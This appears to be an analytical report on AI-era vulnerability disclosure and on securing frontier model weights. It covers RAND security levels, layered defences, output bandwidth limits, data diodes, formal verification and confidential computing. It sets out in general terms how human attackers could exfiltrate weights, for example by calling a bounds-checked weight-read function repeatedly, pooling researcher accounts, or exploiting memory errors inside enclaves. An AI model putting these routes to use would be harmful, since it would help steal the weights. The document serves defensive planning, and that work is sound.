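InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that Anil Madhavapeddy argues AI agents can build exploits from public clues even before a flaw is announced, and that keeping the flaw secret while preparing a fix is therefore less useful. *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (Zorz, 2026) reported on 27 October that attackers were exploiting a flaw in the Brotli compression library. Patched versions of Node.js, a widely used JavaScript platform, were available, but other software contains the library and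 may also need a fix.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time before the company publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity, and to 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explains that AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw, and that the change applies from 2027. Volunteers who could not meet the old deadline may find the new ones even harder to meet.

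Better data could show which side is gaining. One useful measure is how often independent searches find the same flaws. If two teams search one program, a rough estimate of its total number of flaws is

total ≈ first team's flaws × second team's flaws ÷ flaws that both found

Suppose each team finds 100 flaws. If 50 are the same, the program has about 200, and the teams have already found 150 of them. If only five are the same, it has about 2,000, and fixing everything they found would barely slow an attacker down. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws.

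Early signs suggest that separate searches are finding some of the same flaws. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that people were already publicly discussing a third of OpenAI's kernel flaws. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's records in September and more than 1,600 in November, although late record-keeping may explain part of the sudden increase. A high overlap would suggest that fewer flaws remain undiscovered, but it would also mean that attackers can find the unfixed ones.

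The timing of real attacks would be more direct evidence. If attackers increasingly exploit flaws within days of a fix, while users still take weeks to install it, attackers are gaining from the delay. If attacks on old, previously unknown flaws become rarer even though people search harder for them, the clean-up is working. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 CVEs it traced to Anthropic. That is mildly reassuring, but many of the flaws are recent and some attacks go unnoticed.

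The most relevant number for the security of model weights is how long an AI company takes to install a fix on the machines that hold them. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but it is hard to tell how much safer the weights are without knowing how long each fix took or what kinds of flaws were involved.

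## Secure data centre designs for frontier model weights

A company's software will contain unreported flaws however quickly it installs fixes, and the strictest designs for protecting weights assume this. They surround the software with barriers so that an attacker who takes over one program still cannot get the model out. Memory-safe code makes a takeover less likely. How much this adds to security depends on which program the attacker would take over and which barriers would remain.

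### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND (2024) based its 38 attack routes on published cases and interviews with about 30 experts, who also estimated how likely each route was to succeed. The table sorts the routes into RAND's nine groups. The last column is a rough judgement, based on the route descriptions, of how many routes in each group can depend directly on a memory error.

| Group | Routes | Can depend directly on a memory error |
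|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 4 |
| Misusing existing passwords and keys | 4 | 0 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 1 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 0 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 1 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 1 |
| Physical access | 7 | 0 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 0 |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 38 | 7 |

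The first group contains seven of the 38 routes, or 18 percent, but its share of the risk may be different. An attacker who can run code on a company's machines can use that access to steal passwords or reach a less protected copy of the weights, which makes routes in several other groups possible. Some of the remaining routes are very effective without any software flaw. The experts estimated that bribery would give a capable criminal group a 60 to 80 percent chance of success against an average technology company, and a top state agency a chance of more than 80 percent.

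Memory safety also does not help with most weaknesses of the models themselves. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) describes 31 classes of these weaknesses, most of them fundamentally different from ordinary software flaws.

RAND's five security levels build on one another, so a company at SL4 also needs everything from SL1 to SL3.

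| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers | Examples of new requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None specified | Software updates within about two weeks |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | None specified | Weights kept only on servers, security updates on production systems within 21 days |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 | Restricted interfaces to the weights, critical updates on production systems within 7 days |
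| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 4 | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 | An isolated network or purpose-built hardware for the weights |

None of RAND's security levels mentions memory-safe languages. The closest requirement is at SL1, where RAND asks for processors with features that block some memory corruption. SL2 adds NIST's general framework for secure software development. RAND probably left out memory-safe languages partly because a company can't choose the language of its GPU driver or operating system, which other people wrote.

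At SL4, RAND does not trust software assurances at the most critical points and wants hardware to enforce the rules there. The checks in a memory-safe language are a software assurance, since they depend on the compiler and libraries working correctly. Rewriting a gateway in Rust would therefore not be enough to meet SL4, though it might still be a good idea.

### The arithmetic of independent layers

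RAND calls two layers independent if each should stay secure even when an attacker has completely defeated the other. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the company has to treat the whole system as failed.

If the layers are independent, the chance that an attacker gets through all of them is the product of the chances for each. The next table uses invented figures. Its last column adds a 1 percent chance that the attacker can exploit a flaw in something all the layers share, such as the Linux kernel.

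| Layers | Each fails 20 percent of the time | Each fails 10 percent of the time | 20 percent each, plus a 1 percent shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 percent | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 4 | 0.16 percent | 0.01 percent | 1.2 percent |
| 8 | 0.0003 percent | 0.000001 percent | 1.0 percent |

Suppose memory-safe code halved each layer's chance of failing. With two layers, the total risk would fall from 4 percent to 1. With eight layers, the risk would already be close to zero, so the reduction would be negligible. In the last column, going from four layers to eight barely reduces the risk, because the shared flaw accounts for nearly all of what remains. In a design with many layers, memory safety is therefore most valuable in the components that several layers depend on.

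If a company runs its gateway, image decoder and inference server in separate containers on one machine, a single flaw in the shared kernel or a driver can defeat all three layers. A low-bandwidth cable is a better second layer because its speed limit doesn't depend on that kernel.

RAND asks for so many layers because the strongest attackers have many zero-days. Defences that work against an attacker with two zero-days may fail against one with fifty, and AI systems that search for memory errors make it easier to collect that many.

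### Code that can read the weights

A company could put strong barriers around its weights and still leave too much code inside those barriers. At SL3, RAND recommends that any code that can read the weights offer only simple functions and use as little outside code as possible. Employees would use the model through these functions and could not open the weight files.

Memory safety alone does not make such a function safe to offer. Suppose a function returns the weight stored at a given position, after checking that the position is within the array. It never makes an out-of-bounds access, but an employee can still copy the whole model by calling it for each position in turn. A one-terabyte model with two bytes per weight has 500 billion weights, so at a million calls per second this would take less than six days. RAND also warns about functions that return single weights. It gives the same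 warning about functions that let the caller choose how to score the model's output, because an engineer can work out the weights from the scores.

RAND suggests three safer arrangements for SL3. The first is a narrow interface, such as one that accepts text and returns only the model's answer. The second lets researchers run any code on a server that can send out very little data. In the third, they work without restrictions on an isolated network, in a room where nobody may bring storage devices in or out. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work fits none of these, because it gives full access to the weights.

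SL4 goes further and allows only programs that have passed a strict security review. RAND thinks popular machine learning platforms would probably fail this review, so a company would have to put great effort into securing one or build its own. If it builds its own, using a memory-safe language adds much less work than rewriting an existing platform in one, because the developers are writing new code anyway.

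Isolated networks also depend on software more than they might seem to. RAND cites a study by the security company ESET, which examined 17 malware systems that reached isolated networks on USB devices over 15 years. Almost half exploited a software flaw to run automatically when someone plugged in the device. One expert told RAND that classified networks meant to have no outside connection had about 300 unintended communications a year. SL4 therefore includes test software, placed next to the weights, that keeps trying to reach the internet.

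### Limits on outgoing data

An output limit restricts how much data can leave the protected machines. The time a thief needs to copy a model is

time = size of the weights in bits ÷ bits per second

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a 1 megabit per second link takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

A thief may not need to copy all of a model's data. If the developer stores each weight in 16 bits, the thief can reduce it to 4, which makes the copy four times smaller, and the compressed model often still performs decently. RAND also warns that as little as a quarter of the weights in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, might be dangerous on its own. It recommends assuming that a model's useful size is at least ten times smaller than its size in memory.

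| Limit | Full terabyte | 4-bit copy (250 GB) | A quarter of the 4-bit copy (62.5 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 6 days |
| 5 percent of the weights per year | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 71 years | 18 years |

RAND suggests the 5 percent cap for SL4 and gives the last row as an example for a research server at SL3. (RAND converts 400 kilobytes per hour to roughly 100 bits per second, but it is nearly 900.) RAND also suggests a monthly allowance of 1 gigabyte per researcher, for at most 50 accounts. A thief who controlled all 50 could take the 4-bit copy in five months, so the number of accounts matters as much as the allowance.

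RAND reports that its experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate use. Others thought they were ineffective and that no company could apply them without severely harming legitimate use.

The two sides may have had different services in mind. For a one-terabyte model, the 5 percent cap allows about 13 kilobits per second. If a token is about four bytes of text, that is 400 tokens per second, or 50 each for eight people. A one-megabyte image would take more than ten minutes to send. A small research group could work within this limit, but a public chatbot could not unless the company ran a very large number of separate installations. RAND allows several protected installations, each with its own copy of the weights. If the cap applied to each one separately, an attacker inside 20 of them could take a different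 5 percent from each and have the whole model in a year.

A bandwidth limit also works only if someone notices the theft in time. At 1 megabit per second, the security team has between 6 and 93 days to detect it, and the stolen data may look like ordinary answers from the model. But unlike a memory-safe language, the limit works against a bribed employee.

Output limits do little against distillation, in which someone collects many of a model's answers and trains another model to imitate it. The service is supposed to send all the data that leaves this way.

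### Secure inference data centres

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, August 2026) describes an SL5 facility that RAND believes can be built now with proven technology.

The two positions can be reconciled because the 2024 levels cover training, research, public services and copies on customers' premises, whereas the new design only runs models that have finished training. The design also imposes severe restrictions, including limited connections, fixed software and little physical access. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use, and says the next step is detailed design and prototypes.

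The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which are links that can carry data in only one direction. An optical diode, for example, can have a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other, so no software flaw can make the sensor send data back.

Suppose a data centre has one data diode for incoming prompts and another for outgoing answers. An attacker who corrupts the inference server's memory with a malicious prompt cannot open a reverse shell over the incoming link. But they might still send further commands as prompts and receive stolen data disguised as answers, because the two diodes together carry data both ways. The data centre therefore also needs a check or a limit on the outgoing link.

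The design keeps features to a minimum, and its engineers would use formal methods (mathematical proofs about how a system behaves) for the parts that need the most assurance, including the protocols that the separated parts use to exchange data. The approach extends from the overall concept down to the circuits.

Memory errors are probably more serious in a data centre that rarely changes its software. An ordinary company can patch an inference server within days of learning about a flaw, but such a site may have to choose between running the flawed version and shutting down. Preventing errors before the site opens therefore matters more. A small program that rarely changes is also easier to rewrite in a memory-safe language or prove correct.

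### Formal verification

Memory safety rules out one kind of mistake, whereas formal verification, which SPARK uses, can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input.

A small program on the outgoing link might be meant to let out no more than 50 gigabytes a year. If it is written in a memory-safe language, it can't write outside its buffers. But the programmer may forget to make it keep its running total across restarts, and then anyone who can make it restart can send out another 50 gigabytes. The compiler wouldn't catch this mistake, but an attempt to prove that the total never exceeds 50 gigabytes in a year would fail until the programmer fixed it.

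Even a complete proof doesn't show that 50 gigabytes is a safe limit or that the data contains no weights. It normally assumes that the processor works correctly, so a Rowhammer attack that flips a bit in the running total could break the guarantee. It also doesn't cover data leaving through a second cable.

A Defense One opinion article (2025) cites a DARPA programme as evidence that proofs work in practice. Researchers used proofs to secure a quadcopter's flight software, and expert teams then failed to break in. The article overstates this result by calling the software unbreakable, since the failed attacks show only that those teams did not find a way in. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues the opposite, noting that today's drones do not come with proofs that they cannot crash or cause harm, although such proofs would be very valuable.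 Both can be right, because a proof about software that handles messages is much easier than one about a machine flying through unpredictable weather. Protecting weights is mostly a problem of the first kind.

Size is a greater obstacle. Brookings' *Formal Methods as a Path Toward Better Cybersecurity* explains that the most powerful proof tools became exponentially harder to use as software grew more complicated, and still tend to require specialists, though less so than before.

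AI may lower the cost of formal verification. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project that RAND conceived and funded to test this. Galois and another company, Math, Inc., are trying to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux kernel code that set up connections for WireGuard, a system for encrypted network links. The proof would have to show that the code follows the WireGuard protocol and is memory-safe. A company could use verified code of this kind to connect the parts of a secure data centre. But llama.cpp alone has nearly 300 times as many lines of C++, so even complete success would not mean that anyone could soon verify a whole inference server.

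RAND has also studied the wider question. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a discussion page about a June report of the same title, describes its subject as whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on.

### Confidential computing

Weights have to be unencrypted while a model runs, and Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that prompts do too. Confidential computing limits who can read them by using a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. According to Guo and Tomlinson, this environment keeps out the data centre's operators and the operating system, among others.

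To protect weights this way, a developer can send them in encrypted form and release the key only to an approved program:

1. The protected machine starts the program that will serve the model.
2. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the program.
3. The developer's key service compares the certificate with a list of approved versions.
4. If they match, the service releases the key, and the program decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

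Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed format for such rules. The format is for developers whose customers run a confidential model on their own machines. The company OPAQUE created it. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of certificates from real chips, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*.

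The following table shows which attackers the technology stops, assuming that the hardware works as intended.

| Attacker's position | Can the attacker read the weights? |
|---|---|
| Has stolen the encrypted files | No |
| Administers the machine | No |
| Has escaped from a container on the same host | No |
| Has physical access to the chips | Depends on the hardware |
| Has exploited a memory error in the approved program | Yes |

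In the last case, the attacker's input arrives as an ordinary request and corrupts the memory of a program that already holds the decrypted weights. The hardware can't detect this because the approved program is still the one reading them. The certificate doesn't help either, because it identifies only the code that started, and an attacker can often change what the program does by reusing fragments of its existing code. NVIDIA's threat model, which excludes vulnerable inference code inside the protected area, is consistent with this.

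Confidential computing makes memory safety more important in the approved program, because that program can still expose the weights when the host's operating system, driver and administrators no longer can. If the program is a full copy of vLLM with its video decoders, a large amount of memory-unsafe code still has access to the weights. A company could instead put the decoders in a separate protected area without the key to the weights, and keep the program that holds the weights small.

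After fixing a memory error, the developer has to approve the new version, because its fingerprint is different, and then withdraw approval from the old one. If the old version stays approved, an attacker who controls the host could start it and exploit the flaw.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. RAND set three conditions for using it to protect weights. The protected area must resist physical attacks, which GPU versions did not at the time. The encryption key must come from inside the area and never leave it. The area must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers. A memory error can violate the third condition even if the auditors approved every line of code.

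For SL5, RAND proposed a stricter device that would store the weights, not only the key, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The device would run and fine-tune the model, but its hardware would have no way to output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and left several questions open, including how devices should share weights during training and how to stop someone from inferring the weights from fine-tuning results.

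### NIST's draft on AI data centres

In their July 2026 draft for NIST, Guo and Tomlinson devote a separate section on threats to accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). They count firmware and drivers as part of the attack surface and warn that these often lack sufficient monitoring. Their software section focuses on the supply chain. In December 2022, for instance, attackers replaced a package that PyTorch depended on with a malicious one.

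Guo and Tomlinson do not mention memory-safe languages in their draft. They recommend hardware that checks software before running it, confidential computing, and zero trust, which means checking every user, device and program on each request instead of trusting anything inside the network. They also recommend "verification-by-design", by which they mean early testing, monitoring and compliance checks, not mathematical proof.

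They identify a conflict of interest that affects all these measures. In a shared data centre, customers want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator wants to protect the site from malicious code and attacks by customers. A measure that satisfies one party may worry another. For example, encryption that hides a customer's program from the operator may also hide an attack.

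The draft is a basis for later guidelines and sets no requirements. Its authors believe that AI data centres lack established security standards of their own. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* similarly finds that the most commonly used standards were not designed for AI training.

### Disclosures and known intrusions

AI companies have published some information about how they protect data in use. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) cites white papers by OpenAI and Anthropic on running models in protected areas, and reports that OpenAI was testing private inference in November. Cohere already sells private inference and, according to Kerner, plans to publish all the software that serves its models so that auditors can check it.

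These services mainly protect customers' prompts from the company, rather than the company's weights from thieves. The same hardware can do both, but a public description of how a company protects prompts is weak evidence about how it protects weights. Companies' safety frameworks are more directly relevant, since some specify which attackers a model's security should withstand. In 2024, RAND found that these frameworks did not yet contain concrete plans for the necessary security measures.

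Known intrusions and leaks give some idea of how attackers get in. The first five cases in the table come from RAND, and the last from Miller.

| Case | Known cause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's and Mistral's models, 2023 and 2024 | People with approved access, according to public accounts | Weights spread online |
| PyTorch's pre-release version, 2022 | A malicious package replaced a real one | Attackers took sensitive data from users' machines |
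| Microsoft's AI researchers, 2023 | An access token with too many permissions | 38 terabytes of internal data exposed |
| NVIDIA and other technology companies | Targeted phishing, hijacked phone numbers and similar methods | A group that included teenagers reached sensitive information |
| Companies using Ray, a framework for running AI across machines, 2024 | Several flaws in Ray | Attackers compromised models, read data and stole computing power |
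| Inference providers, 2026 | A breach or misuse, not yet explained | Someone used secrets from customers' prompts |

The security researcher HD Moore planted fake passwords and other secrets in prompts to AI providers, then watched for attempts to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, later disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in secure enclaves. Miller notes that this is a very small sample. The result also doesn't show that confidential computing failed, because the secrets might have leaked before they entered the enclave or after they left it.

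None of these accounts describes an attacker using a memory error to steal a frontier model's weights. A memory-safe language would not have protected against most of the known causes, such as trusted people, phishing, a malicious package and a badly configured token.

Public cases are a biased sample, however, because a model leaked on a public website is easy to notice, while an attacker with a valuable memory error has good reason to use it quietly. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An earlier RAND study found that a zero-day typically remained unknown to outsiders for five years after an exploit developer found it.

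TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report finding that neither AI companies nor existing data centres could prevent a capable state from stealing weights. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* reaches a similar conclusion about data centres under development, and adds that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. Early planning matters most for hardware output limits and one-way links, which may require changes to a site's cabling and layout, whereas a company can replace a memory-unsafe parser at any time.
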